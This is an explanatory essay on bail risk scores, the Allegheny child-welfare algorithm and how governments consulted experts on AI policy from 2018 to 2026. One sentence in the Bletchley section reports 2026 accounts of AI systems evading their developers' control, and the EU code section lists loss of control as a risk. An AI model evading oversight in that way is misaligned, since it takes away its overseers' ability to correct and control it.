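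On 30 July 2018 more than 100 civil rights, digital rights and community organisations published a joint statement of concerns about bail risk scores. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, announced the statement, and its president, Vanita Gupta, presented it to reporters. According to *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2018), the signers objected to courts adopting the scores as a substitute for money bail. They asked jurisdictions to reconsider using them, and demanded transparency and accountability to the communities whose members are scored.

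The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls instead for courts to end money bail and release most accused people without scoring them. Under this proposal, a court could jail someone before trial only as a last resort, after a hearing in which the defence can challenge the case for detention. A better score would not satisfy the signers, because they objected partly on the basis of what a court owes someone who has not been convicted.

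The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had supported the development of pretrial scores, responded the next day. It said it shared several of the coalition's goals, including less detention, less racial bias and more transparency, but reaffirmed that risk assessments were valuable in reaching them.

### The academics' letter

A year later, researchers argued that the scores also failed on technical grounds. Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, a statement to the commission reviewing pretrial practice in Illinois. The group included computer scientists, lawyers, anthropologists and a sociologist. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard, whose directors signed, counted 27 signers and listed California, Los Angeles and Missouri among the places that received the statement.

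They argued that, by law, judges should consider whether a defendant will flee or seriously harm someone, but many tools measure missed court dates and arrests of any kind. Colorado's tool counted any new criminal filing as a risk to public safety, including one from a traffic stop. Some tools merge missed court dates and new arrests into a single score, which doesn't show judges which risk they need to address. Someone who forgets court dates may need a text message or a lift, while someone who threatens a neighbour may need an order to stay away.

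The signers also objected to the data. They cited research finding that black Americans were 83% more likely than white Americans to have a marijuana arrest at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27, although the two groups used the drug at similar rates. They thought no technical method could correct records like these.

The signers noted that in the data behind the PSA, 92% of people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, nor were 98% of people without the flag. They argued that an accurate tool would predict that nobody will be violent. But overall accuracy means little when violence is so rare. The flag is still informative, since people who have it are about four times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime before trial, 8% against 2%.

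The harder question is whether an 8% chance justifies jailing someone. An insurer may charge a whole group of drivers more because a few of them will crash, but a court that jails people on the same reasoning will mostly jail people who would have hurt nobody. It takes a statistician to estimate the 8% figure, but lawyers and the public are at least as well placed to judge whether it is high enough. The signers also worried that a judge who sees only the word "violence" will imagine a much higher chance, and cited an experiment in which people greatly overestimated the reoffending rate behind a "moderate-high" label.

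The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed* reports a reply from three other academics, the psychologist Sarah Desmarais, the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued for keeping the tools. They said that most tools do not rely on arrest records, and that many already separate flight risk from danger. They granted that researchers usually test the tools against new arrests, but thought researchers should test them against other evidence of crime. Judges also weigh criminal history heavily when they have no score, so removing the software would leave that source of bias in place. They wrote that "no human being is an expert predictor", and Chouldechova likewise cited a large body of research in which statistical tools tended to beat professional judgment.

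This was the defenders' best argument, because a score has to be compared with what a court would do without it. A test in New York City suggested a way for the two camps to find common ground. The Center for Court Innovation, a non-profit research organisation, applied a score to past defendants to see what would have happened. Among those with no later arrest, the score put almost a quarter of black defendants in the high-risk group, compared with 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants. ProPublica had found a similar disparity in Florida.

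The researchers then simulated releasing everyone accused of a misdemeanour or a non-violent felony and using the score only for more serious charges. Pretrial detention fell by more than half, and the racial gap in false positives almost disappeared. Most of the improvement came from the decision about whom to score, which the civil rights groups had been asking courts to consider. But the simulation assumed that judges would follow the rule.

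### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had worked on bail for 44 years, had urged courts to adopt risk scores, reasoning that the data would show judges how rarely released defendants cause trouble. It reversed its position on 7 February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) states that such tools can "no longer be a part of our solution", whatever their science or brand, because the data behind them reflect structural racism.

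The institute was unusually frank in the statement about whose knowledge it had ignored. About three years earlier, its staff had heard objections from civil rights organisations, researchers and people who had been through the system, but had been too focused on ending money bail to listen properly. The institute wrote that it "did not have the right people at the table", particularly people the system had directly affected. It had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

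The institute's statement claimed more than its evidence showed. Some places that had followed the institute's advice released many more people, but many others did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The tools had therefore not delivered what the institute promised. The statement also asserts that using the data behind these tools deepens inequity, but the evidence does not show that the tools made disparities worse than judges would have done alone.

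In the same month, NAPSA (2020), the association of people who run pretrial services, took the opposite position on risk scores. Its new national standards recommended empirically developed risk assessments for the first time and called for a ban on money bail. Practitioners agreed about money bail but disagreed about risk scores. In November, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment statewide.

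### What judges did with the scores

Much of the argument assumed that a score would change what judges do. Kentucky provided an early test when it made risk assessment compulsory. The American Constitution Society (2018), a network of progressive lawyers, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. But according to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months, and that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016 because judges were returning to their old habits.

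A large county in Texas had better results. Researchers compared defendants booked just before and just after the court adopted a risk score. After the change, more defendants went home without paying bail, and detention fell, especially among poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not rise, though other reoffending may have risen slightly.

The strongest evidence on whether scores improve decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so researchers usually cannot tell which of a judge's detentions were unnecessary. To get round this, the researchers chose at random which hearings came with a score. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, they could measure the difference in error rates between the groups, though not either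 rate itself.

The interim data covered 1,891 hearings. Decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions more accurate. Following the PSA alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

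These results come only from Dane County, and "accurate" here means only that the decision matched what the defendant did later. They are still evidence against the claim that the PSA predicts better than a judge. They also suggest that the score influences judges there less than the civil rights groups feared.

### The scores since 2020

After the institute's reversal, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) defended the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, responding to the organisations that had changed their minds. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments* set out the opposing view at greater length, arguing that the tools do not accurately predict how people behave after release.

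Many American courts still use risk scores, the best known being COMPAS and the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's March 2026 review found that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and researchers know little about when the overrides help. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier interviews and observations, where court staff had mixed opinions of the scores and some used them much more than others.

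The scores predict moderately well. Given one defendant who will reoffend and one who will not, the six pretrial tools in one systematic review ranked the reoffender as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few validation studies report calibration, the property that Northpointe's defenders relied on in 2016.

Recent progress in AI hasn't changed these tools much either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one clear case of advanced machine learning in real use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that a handful of facts such as age and past convictions may contain few patterns that a simple formula would miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried replacing the judge with a large language model of the time, and it made worse decisions than the judge.

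## Caseworkers, families and the Allegheny child-welfare algorithm, 2016 to 2026

In August 2016, three months after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using an algorithmic score to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Defenders of bail scores had compared the software with judges, but Allegheny's score was compared with hotline staff, who specialize in such cases. Parents, who know what an investigation does to a family, often disagreed with the staff about what the county should do.

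### What a hotline call sets off

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours can all report a child they are worried about. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens next. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to design the algorithm's score.

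State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Most reports concern neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate those. A call screener gathers the facts and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. If the case is investigated, an investigator visits the home, talks to people who know the family, and has 60 days to finish. In severe cases a court can order the child's removal to foster care.

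Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's records, which hold hundreds of items per case. Since 2016 they have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a court will remove each child in the home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses past child-welfare reports, court and jail records, other county records and birth records for everyone named in the report, including the parents and the alleged perpetrator. It does not use race as an input. It converts each child's risk to a score from 1 to 20, with roughly 5% of children at each score, and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

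If that score is 18 or more and the household has a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. When the score is low and the household has no young children, the screener sees a recommendation not to investigate, which staff can ignore without approval. For other families, the screener sees the number and uses their own judgment. Investigators don't see the score.

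### Who chose what to predict

County officials started the project, asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2018). They also hired two ethicists to review the plan. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the department agreed with the ethicists that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" the tool because it was more accurate than existing decisions.

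The county wanted better and more consistent decisions, and the researchers pursued this aim by predicting which children would be removed from their homes. But a removal is a decision by caseworkers and a court rather than an injury to a child, so removals, like arrests, partly reflect whom officials watch.

The designers also built a similar tool for a county in Colorado, which Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*. The designers chose to predict removal from home because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's own records. Grimon and Mills checked the scores against hospital records that the designers had not used, and found that children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. The score therefore reflects some real danger, but it is far from a certain prediction for any one child. A score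 of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%.

The county also decided which errors to accept when it set the score at which investigation became the default. Only the county could launch the tool or switch it off. Supervisors could overrule the default for individual families but could not change the default itself. Parents could attend community meetings about the county's models but had no vote on them.

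Outsiders had trouble checking the design. Eubanks (2018), a political scientist who had written a book on automated public services, complained that the county had published the list of variables but refused to release their weights. The county had stated that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. Eubanks inferred that benefits raised the score for the other 55%. This assumes that no family's score stayed the same, and outsiders could not test it without the weights. In November 2018 the county introduced a version that no longer used public benefits. By 2020 it was offering the weights on request (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

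### Wrong scores

During the tool's first 17 months, screeners sometimes saw the wrong score because some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's real history. This software fault made it possible to study whether screeners could tell when a score was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They studied 11,802 reports, from before and after the launch, in which staff had a real choice.

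The county investigated about 45% of these reports both before and after the launch, but the kinds of families it investigated changed. Among reports whose correct score was high enough to make investigation the default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff were therefore paying attention to the tool but not always following it.

The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, staff investigated almost 60% of the families, compared with about 30% of the other families with displayed scores in that range. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. The investigators had not seen the scores, so this is fairly independent evidence that the screeners were right.

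Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the notice making investigation the default appeared by mistake, they investigated 57% of families, compared with 66% of all families for whom it appeared. A screener worried about missing a child in danger might accept these errors, but they lead to some parents being investigated without good reason.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners did well because they could still look up the correct history and had learned the job without a score. That advantage may fade, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that newer screeners followed the scores more closely than did colleagues who had worked there before the tool.

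Long experience has a weakness in this job, because screeners get little feedback on their decisions. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they did not learn what later happened to the families, whether or not the county investigated them. A screener who wrongly dismissed a report might never find out, whereas hill farmers in Cumbria could see whether a fenced sheep lost condition.

### The racial gap and the screeners' reasons

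About half of the county's reports involve a black child, although 13.5% of its residents are black. Critics, including Eubanks, worried that the county might one day use the score alone to decide which reports to investigate, perhaps to save money. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had done this, investigating children who scored 15 or more, the gap in investigation rates between black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the staff's actual decisions.

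County employees then told the researchers about errors in the study's data, such as a single child with several identity numbers. The researchers reran all their analyses on new data from the county and published the results within days as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Share of children investigated, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap |
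|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding still held after the correction, but the corrected table shows that the disparity when staff used the tool was almost the same as before the tool existed. Staff reduced the disparity only in comparison with a policy the county had never adopted.

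In the original data, the score alone was right more often than the staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected data the staff were right more often (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these figures could not show which was more accurate. That uncertainty undermines the ethicists' argument, which depended on the tool being better than existing decisions. The correction also shows how much outside researchers relied on the county, whose employees knew which columns to trust. The county deserves some credit for sharing the data, which few agencies do.

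Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. They found that the staff treated the score as one fact among many. In one report, a friend accused a single mother of using drugs and neglecting her four children. The score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, a recent truancy case, bad teeth and the children's ages. In another case the score was 20, but the caseworker saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody.

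Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families who used public services too high and those who did not too low. For example, a parent who sees a private therapist leaves no record with the county. Five caseworkers thought that people reported black families too readily. One was handling the case of a white 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals, and thought that the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white.

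The staff gave these explanations three to five years after the decisions in the data, so the explanations may not fully account for those decisions. Most of the staff who discussed race said they did not base decisions on it. Still, their reasons fit the pattern in the figures and concern facts that an engineer could not have found in the database.

### What families wanted instead

The screeners wanted a better score or more freedom to ignore it. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports on small-group discussions of a more basic question, whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. Logan Stapleton and other researchers recruited parents, community advocates, adults who had been in the system as children, and people who worked in it.

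Participants worried that the tools would continue or worsen the system's existing problems. They suggested using data to support families, and some of their proposals needed little or no technology. The groups were small and made up of volunteers, so they can't represent every family. Parents who were grateful for an investigation may have been less inclined to join.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. For a hotline worker, it is mainly a child left in danger. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that child welfare operates more as a "family regulation system" for black and Indigenous families, so the investigation itself is harmful. Both harms can be at stake in the same visit. Predicting removals more accurately does not settle how to weigh them against each other, and parents have the most to say about the harm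 of being investigated.

### The audit and the designers' answer

The ACLU requested the county's data and audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights. In 2023 they published *The Devil is in the Details*, which treats design choices as policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, summarises three of their criticisms: risk by association, excessive data collection, and no way to amend past records.

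Risk by association arises because the tool shows only the highest score in the household. Three of the 20 possible scores are 18 or more, so suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring that high. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child reached 18 would be 28% with two children and 39% with three. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller, but larger families still tend to get higher scores. Reports about black children tend to list more children, so the rule probably widens the racial gap.

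The designers had a sensible reason for the rule, because an investigator visits a home and one child in serious danger is reason enough to go. But how to weigh that against the burden on large families is a question for the public as much as for statisticians, and the public could not have learned from the software that someone had already decided it.

The data on mental health care raised a different problem because they often reveal a disability, and the auditors concluded that the tool therefore marked disabled parents as risky. Records of old events also stay on file however much a parent changes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (2023) quoted the team's conclusion that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse. The screeners had made much the same complaint about public records, so the specialists and the families' advocates agreed on this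 point.

The auditors argued that the designers could have made the tool less discriminatory without a meaningful loss of accuracy. According to an article republished by the ACLU of Florida, the auditors asked the county and the designers for comments and got no response.

Two of the designers did answer critics of such tools more generally in 2026, when they and Rittenhouse published their study of 93,650 reports from 2010 to 2019. Like defenders of bail scores, they compare the tool with what people decided without it, and by that comparison the tool did well. Before the county adopted it, a report involving a black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to be investigated than one involving a white child. That gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half, although the evidence for that is weaker.

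They also looked for signs that this equality had harmed children. The share of reports that the county set aside but where a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. The share that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell from 25% to 20% for black children and from 22% to 18% for white children. Fewer fruitless investigations are good for staff and parents.

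The article is more favourable to the tool than the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues, which cover fewer years and count children instead of reports. The overall gap in investigations widened again over time, although the improvement lasted among families with the highest scores. A smaller gap can also come partly from investigating more white families, which does not help a black mother who thinks the county should not have investigated her. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that among the highest-scoring families, investigations rose for both races, slightly more for white children.

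### A randomised trial in Colorado

All the Allegheny studies compare different years or rely on hypothetical decisions, so something other than the tool might explain their results. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of the sister tool in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the score for roughly half of the families, chosen at random. They did not have to look at it, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

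To measure the effect on children, Grimon and Mills linked the reports to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, and the corresponding probability was about 5%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance but not the way of combining them. The evidence that the score helped is therefore good but not conclusive, and it is much better than any for bail scores.

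The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. With the score, they investigated more of the children who later turned out to be in poor health and fewer of the healthy ones. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together the family's history, so they talked more about what had recently changed at home. The social workers also considered the new allegation, which the score did not use. Grimon and Mills estimated that requiring the teams to investigate every high-scoring child would have produced worse results.

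The trial's findings on race are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were black. When staff couldn't see the score, they investigated low-scoring black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this difference seemed to vanish when they could see it. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence that the tool reduced gaps in health between groups of children, but that result came from a software error, and the corrected reductions could be due to chance.

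The trial measured hospital visits and the agency's decisions, so it can't show whether parents found the process fairer. It also tested a different use of scores from the one in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the narrowing in Allegheny's racial gap to the rule that makes investigation the default for high scores, but Grimon and Mills found that such a rule would have done harm in Colorado. An agency that copies the software still has to decide how much freedom to give its staff, and the evidence on that is mixed.

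### Other agencies

An ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) found that by 2021, 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. Several agencies gave up the tools. Illinois paid a company to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) reports that the company's secret model marked too many children as high-risk and missed some who did come to severe harm. Los Angeles County also dropped a private model and later hired the Allegheny designers to build another. Oregon abandoned its tool in June 2022 amid concern about racial bias.

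Even tools that stay in use can create extra work for staff. Saxena and Guha studied one agency for two years and found caseworkers working extra hours to fix problems the algorithms had caused. A simple tool built around the effects of trauma led to better outcomes there, but only after the agency had invested heavily in supporting its use.

In June 2026 Nextgov reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services wanted states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare. The department committed $6 million to states interested in expanding their pilots, according to Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) in *Building and Governing AI Systems*. That paper, published in August, argues that social workers should hold jobs in which they decide how such systems work. At present, as in the AI projects described earlier, developers mostly consult specialists and then make the decisions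 themselves.

Yoo and colleagues set out who makes which decisions on a software team. A data scientist typically chooses what a model predicts and the threshold at which it triggers action, the two choices that mattered most in Allegheny. A product manager decides which problem the team works on next and whether the result has succeeded. Yoo and colleagues think social workers' training suits them particularly well to product management. They also point to NHS England as a model, which requires both the makers and the users of health software to appoint a senior clinician who is accountable for its safety.

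Adding social workers to the team would serve the profession's interests by creating jobs, but the Allegheny screeners' knowledge of dentists, private therapists and repeat reports supports the argument for it. A social worker on the team might have asked early on why the score counted public treatment but not private treatment. Parents would have less reason to welcome the change, because someone from the profession that investigates them would then choose the threshold.

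## Who was consulted on AI policy, 2018 to 2026

Governments writing AI policy have heard outside specialists through expert groups, task forces, forums and summits without giving them a vote, much as Allegheny County did with parents. Critics often judge these bodies by counting who took part. The count is useful, but it also matters whether any of the specialists' advice reached the final text and who chose the question they were asked.

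### Europe's expert group, 2018 to 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy and investment. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Members included people from Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, as well as from universities, a consumer organisation and the digital rights group Access Now. Thomas Metzinger, a member and a philosopher at the University of Mainz, counted four ethicists among the 52.

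Metzinger worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members objected to the phrase, and the April 2019 guidelines discussed such uses as "critical concerns" instead. He accused industry of "ethics washing", or holding ethical debates to delay binding law. He still thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced.

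One of the red lines returned in the group's second report, in June 2019, which advised against scoring individuals on a mass scale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, but it excludes military systems and so does not cover autonomous weapons. It is unclear how much the expert group contributed to the ban, because the Commission, national governments and the European Parliament all shaped the law.

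### New York City's task force, 2018 to 2019

New York's city council was worried about software that agencies already used, for example to match pupils with schools. In 2017 council member James Vacca proposed making agencies publish the source code. Opponents cited security and trade secrets, and that December the council passed a law that set up a task force instead.

Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed about 20 members, including city officials, academic computer scientists and civil rights lawyers. Their expertise was better balanced than the European group's. But officials never gave the members a full list of the automated systems the city was using. Two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council in April 2019 that they could not do the job without it.

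The official report, in November 2019, recommended a central office to coordinate the city's use of such systems, and the mayor created a post for this. The following month the AI Now Institute, a research centre whose co-founder had sat on the task force, published a "shadow report" with its contributors' own recommendations, which included telling the public which systems the city used. Technologists and rights specialists in New York largely agreed with each other, and both were disappointed by City Hall.

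### The Senate forums and the Bletchley summit, 2023

In the United States, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023), the computer scientist and policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt had welcomed the plan that August as a sign that Congress would listen to more than engineers. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the first forum, a closed meeting, along with union leaders and Maya Wiley, president of the civil rights coalition that had opposed bail risk scores.

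More than 150 people spoke at the nine forums. The senators chose the topics and wrote the resulting "roadmap", which they published in May 2024. In it they called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI. On discrimination, they mostly asked for existing law to be enforced and left the details to committees. They were more definite about CSAM, and supported making sure the law covers AI-generated images. Advocacy groups responded with a shadow report.

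Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had a narrower agenda. The government wanted to discuss "frontier AI", the most advanced models, and especially their misuse and the loss of human control over them. Mittelsteadt wrote before the summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had favoured light regulation, but that after he met the heads of leading AI companies that spring, his government began to echo their warnings about AI risk. Mittelsteadt writes only that the meeting "appeared" to cause this shift, and Sunak may have had other reasons.

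About 100 people attended the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including a few from civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, among them the Trades Union Congress, signed a letter objecting that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories wanted to discuss harms already happening, such as unfair dismissal by algorithm. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned fairness and human rights, but the summit's main practical result was government testing of frontier models.

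The letter was right about the guest list, but the choice of subject looks better now than it did to many critics at the time. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts alarming reports that year of AI systems evading their developers' control.

### The European code of practice, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It left the details to a code of practice, which is voluntary but gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the Act.

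The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. It says nearly 1,000 people joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, including model makers, other businesses, academics and civil society. *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) puts the eventual number of participants at more than 1,400.

Model makers also had special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model makers, according to *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. The two groups replied that only a superficial reading of the numbers supported this. The Commission had approved nearly 400 organisations, but most could comment only in writing or in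 large meetings. Euronews (2025) reported the groups' conclusion that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and weakened the rules.

Late in the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, the largest American companies met privately with officials and were the only participants to see the newest text, according to Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The experts chairing the drafting planned extra workshops for civil society after the third draft. Two campaign groups then complained to the EU's ombudsman, alleging that consultancies helping with the code had conflicts of interest.

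The justification for the makers' special access was that they would have to carry out the measures, they knew which tests were practical, and a voluntary code is useless if no company signs it. Meta refused to sign even the final version. But the makers could have discussed feasibility in workshops without seeing the text privately, and their knowledge of how to run tests did not qualify them to decide which harms to test for.

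The main dispute was over which harms to include. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks, from "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, of March 2025, required companies to assess only the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other risks became optional. That list, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, includes discrimination, privacy, major accidents, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

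In *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), civil society groups asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, not to let the code abandon fundamental rights and the protection of children.

The drafters gave a legal reason, reading the Act as covering only risks that result from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), one of the objectors, called this too narrow in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT cited Recital 110, a passage in the Act's introduction that gives bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so both readings were arguable.

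Under the drafters' reading, sexual abuse images ranked lower because they are so easy to make. A small, old image generator can produce a sexual picture of a real child or a former partner, so the harm does not depend on the most advanced models. The ranking is sensible if the aim is to find dangers that only the largest models pose. But for a victim, that ease is a reason to treat the harm as more urgent, and the largest models can cause it too.

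The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The selected list still names the same four groups of risk. Companies must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He also joined a group of members who complained about late removals. The human rights organisation WITNESS concluded in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that private companies' interests had come before civil society's requests.

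### Canada's thirty days, 2025

In September 2025 Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force of more than two dozen people to help write a national AI strategy, and gave them and the public about 30 days to contribute. Most members came from business, investment and academia. The government set the themes, which included research, adoption, infrastructure and public trust. More than 11,000 people responded, and officials used language models to help summarise the responses.

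Rights organisations and academics objected that the task force had too few people who understood AI's harms, and that a month was too short for groups without paid policy staff to respond. They set up a rival People's Consultation on AI with its own questions and a longer deadline. Unlike the task force's members, they could control the agenda, but the government had no duty to read the answers.

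### Europe's panel on child safety online, 2026

Health researchers led the next big European consultation. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a panel on children's safety online and possible age limits for social media. The co-chairs she chose were Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist at Ulm University, and Maria Melchior, an epidemiologist at the French health research institute INSERM who studies mental health and addictive behaviour.

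The European Commission's *Special panel on child safety online* lists the people invited to the panel's three meetings between March and June 2026. The panel had no permanent members, and officials invited a different group each time. The table sorts them by their published job titles. A few people attended more than once, so the 81 places went to 69 people.

| | March: evidence | April: existing laws | June: recommendations |
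|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Youth representatives | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Doctors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Computing and engineering | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Employees of technology companies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the others were psychologists, social scientists, lawyers, and staff of children's charities and parents' associations. Nobody attended as a survivor of online abuse, though some participants may have been survivors. The youngest participants whose ages the Commission gives were 15 and 17, and the limit under discussion would mostly affect younger children.

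The participants did not vote. The co-chairs alone were responsible for the recommendations (Fegert and Melchior, *Child safety online*, 2026). The co-chairs also met people from industry, national governments and civil society outside the panel, so companies were consulted although they had no seat on it.

Their July report recommends an EU-wide restriction on social media, AI companions and similar services for children under 13. Younger children could use suitable services only with parental consent and supervision, or for education. Fegert and Melchior also want to require providers to show that a service is safe before offering it to minors. They ask for rules on detecting child sexual abuse in private messages, an issue that cryptographers and child-protection groups had been fighting over for years.

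The co-chairs acknowledged that early results from countries with outright bans suggest most minors find a way round them. Fegert and Melchior still think that a ban can change habits over time. They compare it with laws against the corporal punishment of children, after which attitudes in Germany and Sweden took more than a generation to change. The comparison is optimistic, because those laws required adults to change their own behaviour, while an age limit also has to work on children who want to get round it.

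Helen Mason, who runs Child Helpline International and attended the April meeting, said in *CHI Welcomes Recommendations Placing Children's Rights and Platform Responsibility at the Centre* that the recommendations "echo what many child rights experts on the Special Panel have long advocated". Germany's federation of youth organisations, the Bundesjugendring, disagreed with the age limit. In its 2026 response, it warned against blanket restrictions and wanted governments to regulate the platforms instead of excluding young people.

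On 8 September more than 140 organisations and experts sent von der Leyen the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the 'Child safety online' report* (2026). They welcomed the burden of proof and asked for four more things:

- binding standards for what counts as safe at each age up to 18
- certification of every service open to minors before its launch and before any update
- a board of independent experts, with child rights specialists and young people on it
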